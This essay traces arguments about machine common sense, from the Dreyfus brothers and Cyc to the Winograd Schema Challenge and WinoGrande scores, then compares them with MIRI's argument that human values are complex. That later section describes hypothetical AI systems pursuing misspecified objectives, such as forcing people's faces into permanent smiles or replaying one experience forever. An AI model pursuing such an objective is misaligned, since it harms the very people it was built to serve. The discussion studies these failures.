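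Their view of learning was more mixed. Neural networks had just become popular again. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt had built perceptrons, simple networks that learned to classify patterns from examples, and had argued that specifying a machine that learns is easier than specifying the behaviour it should learn. A 1969 critique by Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits only for single-layer networks, but most researchers took it as the end of the whole approach. The brothers wrote that if networks with more layers succeeded, that might show that people act intelligently without any theory of the world.

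They then argued that a network has to extend what it learned from its examples to new cases of the same type, but the examples don't settle what counts as the same type. Someone who sees 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8, because each number doubles, or with 7, because the gaps grow by one. People mostly share a sense of which continuations are reasonable. A designer can make a network agree with them by restricting what it can learn, but then the network relies on the designer's good sense and won't adapt when the context changes.

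The brothers argued that a network must share people's sense of which responses are appropriate if it is to reach humanlike generalisations from its own experience. They took this to mean that it must share human needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that moves and can get hurt. They hedged much of the surrounding discussion, writing that a network would "perhaps" also need the brain's size and architecture, and that networks "may" face the commonsense problem as rules had. But they stated the claim about needs and bodies without qualification, and gave little argument for it beyond the authority of Heidegger and Wittgenstein.

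A network with no body or needs would count against this claim if it handled unfamiliar everyday situations much as people do. The brothers have a possible defense, because they exempted networks that a trainer teaches to make particular associations. A language model is a borderline case, since nobody chooses its associations one by one, but it learns from text by people who have bodies and needs. A defender could fairly say that the model gets its sense of what is similar from those people, but would then be conceding that a network can acquire this sense without having the needs.

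If only a creature with human needs could acquire common sense, then any machine with common sense would already want some of what people want. But if a machine can acquire common sense from text alone, it might not want any of those things.

### Davis, Marcus and DARPA

By the 2010s programs could extract statistics from huge collections of text. But in 2015 Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, a computer scientist and a psychologist at New York University, called progress on common sense, on the whole, "frustratingly slow" in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*. They had in mind questions like whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin in a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

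They tested Google Translate from English into German, which uses one verb for labouring and another for functioning. It chose the right verb for both "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working," because the German word for each subject often appeared near that verb in the text it had learned from. When a few words separated the subject from the verb, it made mistakes. It used the verb for functioning in "The electrician who came to fix the telephone is working," and the verb for labouring when the sentence was about a telephone on a desk. The program had been relying on which words occur close together, and this resembled knowledge of electricians only in short sentences.

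Careful analysis had worked in a few areas, such as categories, time, and the effects of simple actions. People had also built large knowledge bases by hand, collected facts from crowds of volunteers and paid workers, and mined the Web, which gave better results for categories (Lassie is a dog) than for other kinds of knowledge. Davis and Marcus thought each method was valuable but none was sufficient, partly because of what they called the long tail. A few cases are very common, and an immense number are each very rare. Readers understand "moldy blueberry soda" at once, for example, though hardly anybody has ever written the phrase. A method that learns the common cases therefore makes quick progress to a mediocre level and then slows down.

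Their paper covers both hand-written rules and learning, but its evidence on learning concerns the methods of its time. They were very confident, and correct, that nobody had come close to building a satisfactory commonsense reasoner. They were more careful about the future. They found it hard to see how programs could reach human-level understanding unless researchers paid more attention to common sense, but they gave no date and did not say it was impossible. A system that kept improving on rare cases as it read more text, with nobody working on common sense as such, would count against their view. Detecting that improvement requires a good test, and Davis later told Communications of the ACM that he didn't think the field had very good metrics.

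DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, took up the problem in 2018. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, Gunning (2018) called machine common sense a critical but missing part of AI, and a "potentially unbounded problem." His examples were knowing whether an elephant fits through a doorway and understanding "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York." He proposed building one system that learns from experience as a small child does, starting with how objects behave, what people and animals are trying to do, and how to find its way around. He proposed a second that reads the Web, somewhat like a research librarian, and can then answer everyday questions about text and pictures. The programme also worked on benchmarks for measuring progress, which *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) described as one of its more interesting features.

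Gunning was proposing a research plan, and he predicted only that a focused effort along these lines could make progress. That prediction would have been weakened if both strategies had failed. It would also have been weakened, in a different way, if systems built for another purpose had succeeded, since that would suggest the special effort was unnecessary. Neither strategy depended on people entering facts one at a time, as Cyc had. Gunning agreed with Lenat that people rarely state their common sense, but he still thought a machine might learn a good deal of it from what they write.

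## How pretrained language models passed the Winograd Schema Challenge

In 1995 Lenat used a pair of sentences about police and demonstrators to argue that a machine couldn't pick up common sense by reading. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed testing machines on pairs like this one. He named the test the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis has the best-known pair. In one of Winograd's sentences, the city councilmen refuse the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other, because "they" advocated violence.

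At the time, it seemed reasonable to think a program would need commonsense knowledge to answer such questions. Within a decade, language models were getting about 90% of them right, and several of the people behind the challenge concluded that it had been a poor test of common sense.

### How the test works

Levesque meant the challenge to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The Turing test rewards deception, and its results are hard to evaluate. In the challenge, a machine instead answers questions about what a pronoun refers to, and each question has a right answer. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wanted that answer to be obvious to any human reader but hard to find by simple tricks.

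*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis et al., 2022) lists six design rules for a Winograd schema, which is a pair of sentences. Under these rules, the sentences are identical except for a word or two, both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun, and the pronoun naturally refers to something different in each.

Two more rules exclude shortcuts. A schema can't be solvable just from knowing which words can go together. Asking whether women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic breaks this rule, since pills don't get pregnant. A schema also can't be solvable from how often words appear together, which rules out a racecar zooming past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" are often found together. Finally, both sentences have to sound so natural that a reader might not notice the ambiguity.

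The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." "It" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. To see this, a reader needs to know that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small. Other schemas require knowledge of people. In one, Bob has put Charlie through college, and Charlie now behaves as if Bob had done nothing for him. If the next sentence says that "he" is very hurt, "he" refers to Bob, but if it says that "he" is very ungrateful, "he" refers to Charlie.

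The pairs make the test hard to cheat. The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random. Any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word points to the same noun in both sentences, so it gives the right answer for only one of them. A program that always picks the noun closest to the pronoun, for example, should score 50%, the same as guessing.

Writing good schemas was slow. Davis wrote most of them over a month in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour, and many promising ideas failed. For example, "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish" looked like half of a schema, with "worthless" as the other word, but people talk about foolish mistakes much more often than foolish books. The collection that most researchers used has only 273 sentences, which is plenty to distinguish a program that guesses from a person who gets 95%, but too few to measure small differences.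 If ten programs all guess, there is more than a one in three chance that the best of them scores above 55%.

### The 2016 contest

The challenge ran as a competition only once, at an AI conference in 2016. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reported that six systems entered and none got past the first round. That round used 60 pronoun questions drawn mostly from published writing instead of Winograd schemas, which are harder to collect because they must come in pairs. The highest score was 58%, by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, and New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* page records that the organisers awarded no prizes. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) tried the candidate questions on 21 people, and 91% of the answers matched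 the intended ones.

Liu's 58% is 35 correct answers out of 60. If every question had two possible answers (a few had more), a program that guessed at random would score at least that well about one time in eight, and at least one of six such programs would do so more than half the time. So the contest gave no good evidence that any entrant could do the task.

Most of the other entrants relied on hand-built knowledge that covered only the facts needed for the published examples. They failed on new examples for the same reason that expert systems failed outside their speciality. According to Kocijan and colleagues (2022), a program that Sharma described in 2019 solved 84.2% of 285 sentences when people supplied the background knowledge and translated the sentences into its formal language, but fewer than half when software did the translating. The program's reasoning was mostly adequate, and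 the bottleneck was getting the knowledge and the sentences into it.

### Answering by comparing probabilities

In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018), two researchers at Google, skipped that step by using language models trained only to predict text. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate, so in the trophy example one version ends with "the trophy is too big" and the other with "the suitcase is too big." They chose the candidate whose sentence the model assigned the higher probability. They never asked the model a question or gave it any facts about trophies.

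They tried two ways of scoring. Full scoring uses the probability of the whole sentence. Partial scoring uses only the words after the candidate:

`partial score of c = P(words after c | all the words up to and including c)`

The difference between full and partial scoring matters because some nouns are more likely than others before the deciding word appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "because" the model gives "the suitcase" a probability of 0.03 and "the trophy" 0.01, and that it gives "is too big" a probability of 0.004 after "the suitcase" and 0.010 after "the trophy." Full scoring multiplies the two steps and gets 0.00012 for the suitcase and 0.00010 for the trophy, so it wrongly picks the suitcase. Partial scoring compares only 0.004 with 0.010 and picks the trophy. On the 273 schemas, partial scoring generally did better.

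A single model trained on ordinary text scored 56.4% with this method. The previous best result, from a system that combined a trained network with hand-built knowledge bases, was 52.8%, which is within the range of guessing. A group of ten models trained on several kinds of text reached 61.5%. Trinh and Le then collected nearly a million web documents that shared the most words and phrases with the test questions, most of them stories with long chains of events. A single model trained on this text scored 62.6%, and adding four such models to the group raised its score to 63.7%. They used the questions, though not the answers, to choose this text, so the gain from it is a little suspect. Even so, 63.7% is far above what guessing would produce.

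They also checked which words decided each answer by finding where the two candidates' probabilities differed most. In 97 of 133 cases, the word that distinguishes the schema's two sentences (such as "big") was among the top two. This is some evidence that the models were responding to the right part of the sentence.

The effect found in 2018 was real, but it was small and fragile, and the paper drew criticism. Saba (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, claimed to find three serious flaws in it and argued that data-driven approaches could not be serious models of the reasoning that language understanding needs. Trichelair and colleagues (2018) made the more specific complaint that 37 of the 273 sentences break the rule about word frequency. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, which is easy to guess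 because people talk about repairing roofs much more than repairing trees. The group of models got 83.8% on these sentences and 60.6% on the rest. In about half of the schemas, the two parties can be swapped and the sentence still makes sense. Swapping them lowered the score on those schemas from 63.4% to 53.4%, which is not clearly better than guessing.

### More text and further training

The method should improve as the model gets better at predicting text. A model is more likely to predict "big" than "small" after "the trophy doesn't fit because the trophy is too" if its training text includes many accounts of things that didn't fit, such as sofas, feet and keys, even if hardly any of them involve a trophy. A larger body of text has more of these cases, and a larger network can learn more of what they have in common. Nobody has to write down the general rule about containers, so Lenat's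 point that people don't bother to state such rules matters much less than he thought.

OpenAI's GPT models are the cleanest evidence, because each was larger than the last and trained on more text. Without any training on such questions, the first model, from 2018, scored 55.3% on the 273 schemas, GPT-2 scored 70.7% in 2019, and GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020. The three evaluations differed in some details, but not nearly enough to explain a rise of 33 points in two years.

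Other researchers fine-tuned models already trained on text, meaning they trained them a little more on questions similar to the schemas. At first this did not work. In 2018, a set of standard language tests called GLUE included schemas rewritten as a true-or-false task. For example, the program has to determine whether the sentence about the councilmen implies that the demonstrators feared violence. Always giving the more common answer scores 65.1%. Systems based on BERT, a language model from Google, did no better, while people got about 96%.

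Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, got past this in May 2019. They turned the true-or-false items back into pronoun questions and covered the pronoun. BERT learns during its original training to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, so it can estimate the probability of each candidate in the gap directly. They then trained it further to minimise this penalty, where c₁ is the right candidate and c₂ the wrong one:

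`−log P(c₁) + 20 × max(0, log P(c₂) − log P(c₁) + 0.2)`

The first part of the loss rewards a high probability for the right answer. The second part adds a penalty unless the right answer is at least about 1.2 times as probable as the wrong one. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28, the penalty is about 2.6, more than twice the first part. If it gives them 0.30 and 0.10, the penalty is zero. Ordinary training on text has no such penalty because it doesn't single out two nouns for comparison.

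A small set of well-written questions improved BERT's score far more than millions of generated sentences did. BERT scored 61.9% on the 273 schemas before further training, and 71.4% after training on about 1,300 pronoun questions that undergraduates had written for an earlier study. Kocijan and colleagues also generated 2.4 million practice sentences by finding Wikipedia sentences that use the same noun twice and blanking out the second use. Training on these alone left the score at 61.9%, and training on them before the students' questions gave the final score of 72.5%.

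They suspected that the students' questions were useful because they came in pairs. The model scored 66.3% when trained on only one question from each pair, and 70.3% when trained on the same number of questions in complete pairs. When both halves are present, the model can't reduce its penalty by favouring one noun based on the topic, so it has to use the word that changes. The explanation is plausible, but the difference is only 11 questions out of 273.

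The score then rose to 90.1% by November 2019. RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, scored 83.1% after further training on roughly the same students' questions that had brought BERT to 71.4%. Replacing those questions with a much larger set called WinoGrande added the other seven points.

| Year | System | Training on similar questions | Score on 273 schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
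| 2017 | Network with three knowledge bases | Some | 52.8% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's group of 14 models | None | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | None | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | About 1,300 student-written questions and 2.4 million from Wikipedia | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | Over 40,000 questions from WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | None | 88.3% |

People score between 92% and 96.5% in most studies of the same schemas. One study got only 86.5%, but its method is unclear.

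Of the last two results, GPT-3's matters more to the old argument about common sense. RoBERTa had been trained on tens of thousands of questions that people wrote to teach or test common sense, which could be called a new way of entering knowledge by hand. GPT-3 scored within two points of RoBERTa after training only on ordinary text.

### WinoGrande

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) asked whether models had acquired common sense or were exploiting accidental patterns in the 273 schemas. They built a test of about 44,000 questions meant to exclude such patterns.

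Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote the pairs of sentences for WinoGrande. To keep the sentences varied, each worker had to use a word from a randomly chosen how-to article. Half of the topics were social, involving two people with contrasting traits or roles, and half were physical, involving two objects. Three other workers checked each of the resulting 77,000 questions, and 68% passed. Checkers also rejected questions that people could answer from the words next to the pronoun.

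A checker can't notice a pattern that shows up only across thousands of questions. In one question, William climbs beginner walls and Jason climbs advanced ones because "he" is very weak or, in the other version, very strong. No single word gives the answer away, but "beginner" and "weak" are both faintly negative, and a model can learn to match positive words with positive words and negative with negative. Writers produce this pattern unintentionally.

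Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote an algorithm called AfLite to remove such questions. It works as follows:

1. Train RoBERTa further on 6,000 of the questions and discard them. Use the resulting model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. Train 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, to guess from the numbers alone whether the first or second option is right.
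3. Score each question by the share of classifiers that got it right, counting only those that hadn't trained on it.
4. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, provided that the scores are at least 75%.
5. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions qualify or fewer than 10,000 remain.

Filtering removed questions that very simple classifiers could reliably answer, because such questions probably contain giveaways. About 12,000 questions remained. Before filtering, the questions whose answer was the first option formed a visibly separate cluster from those whose answer was the second. Filtering reduced a measure of the distance between the clusters from 2.53 to 0.12, while deleting as many questions at random reduced it only to 2.51.

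The filtered questions were much harder for machines. Trinh and Le's method scored 50.9%, about chance, and BERT scored 64.9%. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on all roughly 41,000 training questions, including those AfLite had rejected. The majority answer of three human workers was correct 94.0% of the time. RoBERTa fell to 50.0% when it could see only the words from just before the gap to the end of the sentence, so it was using the earlier words too.

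RoBERTa scored at chance when trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, but reached 74.7% when trained on about 10,000 questions from the unfiltered set. AfLite makes the test harder by deleting questions that are easy to answer from RoBERTa's own representation of the sentence. Some of these questions may be easy because of accidental cues, but others may be easy because the representation captures real knowledge, such as that a tired person wants to sleep.

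Training on WinoGrande also improved RoBERTa's score on COPA, a test in which a program chooses the more plausible cause or result of a given event. RoBERTa scored 86.4% after training on COPA alone and 90.6% after training on WinoGrande and then COPA. A model that had learned only tricks about pronouns shouldn't have improved, so this is modest evidence that some of what it learned was more general. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned, however, that the high scores might instead reflect accidental cues in the older tests.

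By 2021, about two years after WinoGrande's release, a system called UNICORN scored 91.3% on it after training on WinoGrande and other commonsense tests. WinoGrande was meant to require common sense, but Kocijan and colleagues (2022) found that many of its questions were not proper Winograd schemas. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because something was square, and the sentence has already said that the tablecloths are. In another, a duellist prefers a knife to a gun because it could "partially injure them," and it is hard to see what this means. They also found that 56% of the filtered questions had lost their partner, the nearly identical question with a different answer, though Sakaguchi and colleagues had put the share at a third. Without the partner, there is no guarantee that the answer depends only on the word that differs between the two.

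### Did passing show common sense?

Some people had expected the test to fail in this way. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that Winograd's sentence was a great example but only one type among thousands. He predicted that a prize would lead engineers to "seek clever tricks" for one narrow problem, while the question of what understanding is would still be daunting. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said the same year that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge with the right resources, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he and his colleagues got their 2019 result.

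Hofstadter was right that a solution would arrive without settling what understanding is, but less right about how it would arrive. The largest gains came from models built to predict text in general, such as GPT-3, which was not designed to resolve pronouns. Tricks for framing the question also helped, but they relied on the models' general ability, which improved each year.

By 2022 Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped create the challenge, agreed with the critics. They wrote with Kocijan, Marcus and Lukasiewicz that solving Winograd schemas is not a surrogate for commonsense reasoning, let alone intelligence. They admitted that the success of language models contradicted their "expectations and predictions." They thought they had been wrong to assume that a machine would have to resolve a pronoun the way people seem to.

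Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that language models' scores were inflated by lenient scoring, leftover cues in the questions, and overlap with the training text, since the schemas had been on the web for years. When they corrected for these problems, performance dropped significantly. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't identify the right explanation for the choice. The schemas also covered only some kinds of common sense. Only one required reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs, and hardly any touched on crafts or farming. And a model that uses a fact about containers to resolve a pronoun may not use it to plan how to load a van.

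These are good reasons to doubt that the models reason reliably, but some are weaker evidence against the claim that the models have a lot of commonsense knowledge. Elazar and colleagues studied systems with further training on similar questions, and Kocijan and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that the analysis doesn't apply to systems like GPT-3, which had no such training. Leaks could still have helped GPT-3, but it also scored 77.7% on WinoGrande, where chance is 50%. BERT had scored 64.9% after a great deal of practice on that test. Expecting explanations is also demanding, because people resolve these pronouns automatically, without noticing the ambiguity, and many would struggle to say how.

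The paper also concedes that systems which solve the existing schemas are perhaps even likely to solve new ones in other areas. If a model can answer such questions about physical objects, people, and subjects that nobody thought to include, it has much of the knowledge that Lenat wanted to enter by hand. It may still fail to apply this knowledge when the problem takes another form.

Before 2019 the challenge's designers thought that a program would need common sense to pass. After programs passed, they concluded that the test didn't measure it. They may well be right, but a critic can say this whenever programs pass a test, so it carries little weight without independent evidence that the programs lack common sense. As evidence, they noted that language models of the time often gave nonsensical answers, and that GPT-3 failed on an example about children's stories from a 1972 thesis. Davis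 had also observed that AI tended to have much more trouble with concrete matters, such as a pot that someone knocks off a counter, than with abstract ones, such as whether machines can be conscious.

By 2020, large language models seem to have acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge, in a form that let them predict how a sentence about trophies or ungrateful friends would continue. The challenge probably couldn't show how reliably they would use that knowledge elsewhere. The proposed alternatives, such as having a program answer open questions about a long document or carry out a new task from spoken instructions, would test this better but are harder to mark.

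### Later scores

General-purpose models have continued to do well on WinoGrande but still score below people. *WinoWhat* (2025), which introduced reworded WinoGrande sentences, collects the scores that developers reported on the original. GPT-4 (2023) scored 87.5% after seeing a few examples. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored 83.7%. Meta's LLaMA 2 scored 69.2% with 7 billion parameters and 80.2% with 70 billion, which again suggests that larger models do better. Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model built for research, scored 66.6%.

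All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, and AI has improved so much since then that their scores are a poor guide to what the systems of 2026 get wrong. The remaining gap to 94% is also less informative than it seems, because some of the questions are faulty and a model can lose points on a badly written sentence for reasons unrelated to common sense. Nor does a score in the high eighties show whether a model lacks a particular kind of knowledge, such as knowledge about time or about what other people believe, or makes scattered mistakes across all kinds.

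### Scoring the predictions

The schemas are a narrow test, so the scores in the table below depend partly on other evidence, mainly Cyc's history. Predictions about how machines would get common sense are easier to score than predictions about whether they would ever truly have it. The designers' own expectation is included because Davis was one of the designers and because it affects how much weight to give the schemas as evidence.

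| Who | Prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat | A machine can't learn common sense from text until people have entered a large stock of it by hand | GPT-3 answered 88.3% of the schemas after training on text, with no hand-built knowledge base | Wrong |
| Lenat | A large enough hand-built base will begin to learn by reading, around 1994 | Cyc had not done so by 2023 | Wrong on the date, and probably wrong altogether |
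| Lenat | Machines are brittle because they lack a huge amount of everyday knowledge | Scores rose as models read more text | Mostly right |
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus | People can't write common sense down as usable rules | Cyc never understood ordinary text, and the hand-built systems of 2016 did no better than chance on new examples | Right so far |
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus | A network needs human needs and a humanlike body to generalise from its own experience as people do | Models with neither came close to human scores on the schemas, though they learned from text by people who have both | Probably wrong |
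| Davis and Marcus | Methods that learn the common cases will soon reach a mediocre level and then slow down | The best WinoGrande score went from 79.1% in 2019 to 91.3% in 2021 | Wrong on these tests, open for reliability in general |
| Davis and Marcus | It is hard to see machines reaching human-level understanding unless researchers pay more attention to common sense | Most of the gain came from general text prediction, and some from training sets about common sense | Mostly wrong about the schemas, open for understanding |
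| Davis, with Levesque and Morgenstern | A program that passes the challenge will have common sense | Programs passed, and Davis and Morgenstern denied that they had it | Wrong by their own account, though the models may have more of it than they allow |

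## The argument that human values are complex, compared with the commonsense argument

While Lenat's team was still entering facts into Cyc, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was making a similar-sounding argument about human values. MIRI studies the dangers of AI that is much more intelligent than people. Such an AI might very skillfully pursue whatever objective its builders gave it, so the objective would have to match what people care about. Yudkowsky argued that what people care about is too complicated for anyone to write down.

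He and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made the argument in essays and papers between 2007 and 2015. People often discuss it as a single claim, but it contains at least five:

- Human values have a long description.
- Nobody can write them out by hand.
- A system that learns them from examples may learn the wrong concept.
- Leaving out a small part of them can be ruinous.
- A system can understand them and still not pursue them.

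Claiming that something has a long description is different from claiming that people can't write it by hand, or that a small error would ruin it. People write tax codes by hand despite their length, and a PIN is useless with one wrong digit even though it is very short.

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set a probability of resetting for each outcome. If the device resets 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the user will see tails with odds of 99 to 1. If a machine spits out random amounts of money, the user can set the reset probability at 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, which makes $100 ten times more likely relative to $10 than it was before.

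In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building with his mother inside. The pump doesn't understand English, so he holds up a photo of her and makes the reset probability fall as she gets further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body a long way. The pump also has a Regret Button, and if the user presses it, the pump almost always resets. A burning beam kills him before he can reach the button, and the pump responds to an unpressed button in the same way whether he was unable to press it or had no complaint.

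Suppose he then forbids explosions. His mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He asked for distance when he wanted her to live, and no list of forbidden events would make the wish match what he wants. He also wants her unburned, not traumatised, and in touch with her friends instead of alone on a desert island. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but he would rather avoid it. He would not trade another innocent person's life for hers, and he might hesitate over a murderer's. Each patch covers one such judgment, and there seem to be endlessly many. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

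Yudkowsky put the argument in terms of description length. Because a brain is finite, some finite program would reproduce all the judgments a person would make, but that program need not be short. This is a claim about the values themselves. The Outcome Pump in his essay has no mind, and he stressed in a 2024 note that the essay was not about what an AI could understand.

The story is good evidence that the description is longer than one line, but weaker evidence of how long it is. Burns, trauma and exile might all follow from one idea, such as the mother's wellbeing, much as one general assertion in Cyc replaced a million specific ones. But somebody would then have to define wellbeing, and that definition may account for most of the length. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covers Yudkowsky's ideas, makes this point using the philosopher William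 Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake. The article claims that nobody could encode the list in a page of Python code, since many of its terms seem to have no simple definition that separates the valuable forms from the worthless ones. It rightly grants that nobody can prove this without first settling what makes anything valuable. The claim is still very likely true, because a page of code is so short.

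### The parable about addition

Yudkowsky compared the endless patches on the wish to another of his parables, *Artificial Addition*, in which people add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators look up sums in a table, typed in by experts, that covers numbers up to 100. A calculator gives an error for 200 plus 200. The best experts think calculators are at least a century away from adding as well as a twelve-year-old.

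Everyone in the parable proposes a remedy. One person wants to store enough sums to cover "the common-sense truths that everyone knows." Another objects that experts could never enter that many, and wants a machine that learns about numbers as children do, by looking at sets of apples. A third wants the machine to learn sums by reading the Web, and a fourth proposes a neural network that adds without anyone understanding how. Someone also calls the difficulty a "framing problem," because what "twenty-one plus" equals depends on what comes next. This is a joke about the frame problem, and the parable is plainly about AI.

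Yudkowsky's complaint was that none of the people in the parable was looking for the rule for addition, the missing insight that would make the table unnecessary. He wrote that clever ideas for getting around one's ignorance somehow never work, and gave downloading millions of sums from the Internet as an example. Cyc's history supports his mockery of typing in facts, but machines got most of their common sense in roughly the way he mocked, when people trained neural networks on Web text without knowing how the networks would learn it. Yudkowsky was talking about intelligence in general, which is broader than common sense, but the parable shows that in 2007 he expected little from learning by reading.

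Yudkowsky's use of the parable in the essay on wishes is the most direct textual link between the two arguments, but it is limited. He took from the parable only the comparison with patching, and he didn't say that a machine couldn't learn values from text. The comparison also works for only part of his argument. The table of sums is endless, but the rule behind it is a few lines long, whereas he thought that what lay behind the patches for values was itself huge. So the parable helps explain why listing cases one by one is hopeless, but it gives no reason to think that values have a long description.

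### Values and cats

If nobody can write values down, a machine could learn them instead, and MIRI proposed this long before modern language models existed. The abstract of Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) calls the problem solvable, "but not simply or trivially so," and recommends detailed learning from human values. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), MIRI's technical research agenda, argues that because beneficial behaviour is so hard to specify concretely, researchers need a way to build agents that reliably learn what to value.

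*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares specifying human values to recognising cats in a video. Writing a formal rule that picks out cats is difficult if not impossible, because nobody can say which patterns of pixels make a cat, but people can train a system on examples until it recognises them. Soares suggested that a similar indirect approach might work for values. A 2017 version of the agenda repeated the comparison, and *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), an essay about whether MIRI's researchers should change their minds, quotes the passage.

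MIRI's view of writing values by hand was therefore similar to the Dreyfus brothers' view of writing down common sense, and opposed to Lenat's. Cyc's failure supports MIRI's view, if it is relevant at all. The success of language models doesn't count against that view, because nobody encoded their knowledge by hand.

Soares thought that values would be harder to learn than cats. A cat recogniser classifies images, but a system that learns values has to classify outcomes, and it isn't clear what format the labelled outcomes would have. The system's model of the world may also change after training. Soares gave the example of programmers who want a system to make diamond, and who label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the system later works out nuclear physics, its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no atoms as basic objects.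 It may then find no carbon anywhere and become indifferent between almost all outcomes. People still recognise diamonds after they learn about protons, but Soares thought that giving a machine this ability would take new ideas.

### Examples that teach the wrong concept

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would recognise faces better than people do, and would not mistake tiny pictures for real ones.

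In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky responded with an old story about tanks, which he said might not be true. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. It classifies another 100 photos perfectly, but does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photos. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

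The arithmetic behind the story applies to any learning from examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept is any way of sorting all of them into "yes" and "no," so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of the concepts that remain, so a hundred of them reduce the exponent from 2^65,536 to 2^65,536 − 100, which is hardly any change. The concept a network ends up with therefore depends almost entirely on its inductive bias, which is its tendency, before it sees any data, to favour some concepts over others.

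In Hibbard's case, the training pictures might include smiles, frowns, cats and boats, but no microscopic smiley faces. "Smiles on people" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all of those pictures. A person rejects the second because he knows what he wants the machine to do, and that knowledge isn't in the pictures. New technology can also raise questions that no old example settles. Yudkowsky mentioned Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long public dispute. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off her life support was murder.

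Hibbard was right that a very intelligent machine would know the difference between a happy person and a tiny picture. But his proposal makes the simple recogniser's output the machine's objective, and the machine has no reason to replace that objective when it learns to tell the two apart. Soares notes that Hibbard acknowledged the flaw in 2012.

This claim has a close counterpart in the debate about common sense. The Dreyfus brothers had argued that examples don't settle what counts as a new case of the same type, and Soares credits the tank story to a later work of theirs. For common sense, this worry turned out to be much less serious than it looked. A model that has read an enormous amount of human writing seems to favour the concepts people use, so a few examples, or none, are often enough to point it to the right one. The accidental cues that AfLite removed from WinoGrande suggest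 that the worry still had some basis. Yudkowsky's doubts extended beyond small sets of photos. He wrote that making AI safe would require stepping outside the whole approach of learning from examples that people have labelled. Pretraining on text doesn't quite fit his description, because hardly any of the text is labelled.

He had a second objection to Hibbard, which better learning wouldn't answer. Suppose the machine learned exactly which facial expressions count as smiles. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. It would have learned the concept correctly, but its objective would leave out nearly everything else people value.

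### What a small omission costs

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that leaving out one human value could be almost as bad as leaving out most of them. He imagined a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might care about the feeling of discovery or friendship but not about real discoveries or friends, and spend its time enjoying only the feelings. He thought several such omissions would each destroy nearly all the value of the future, though not every omission would.

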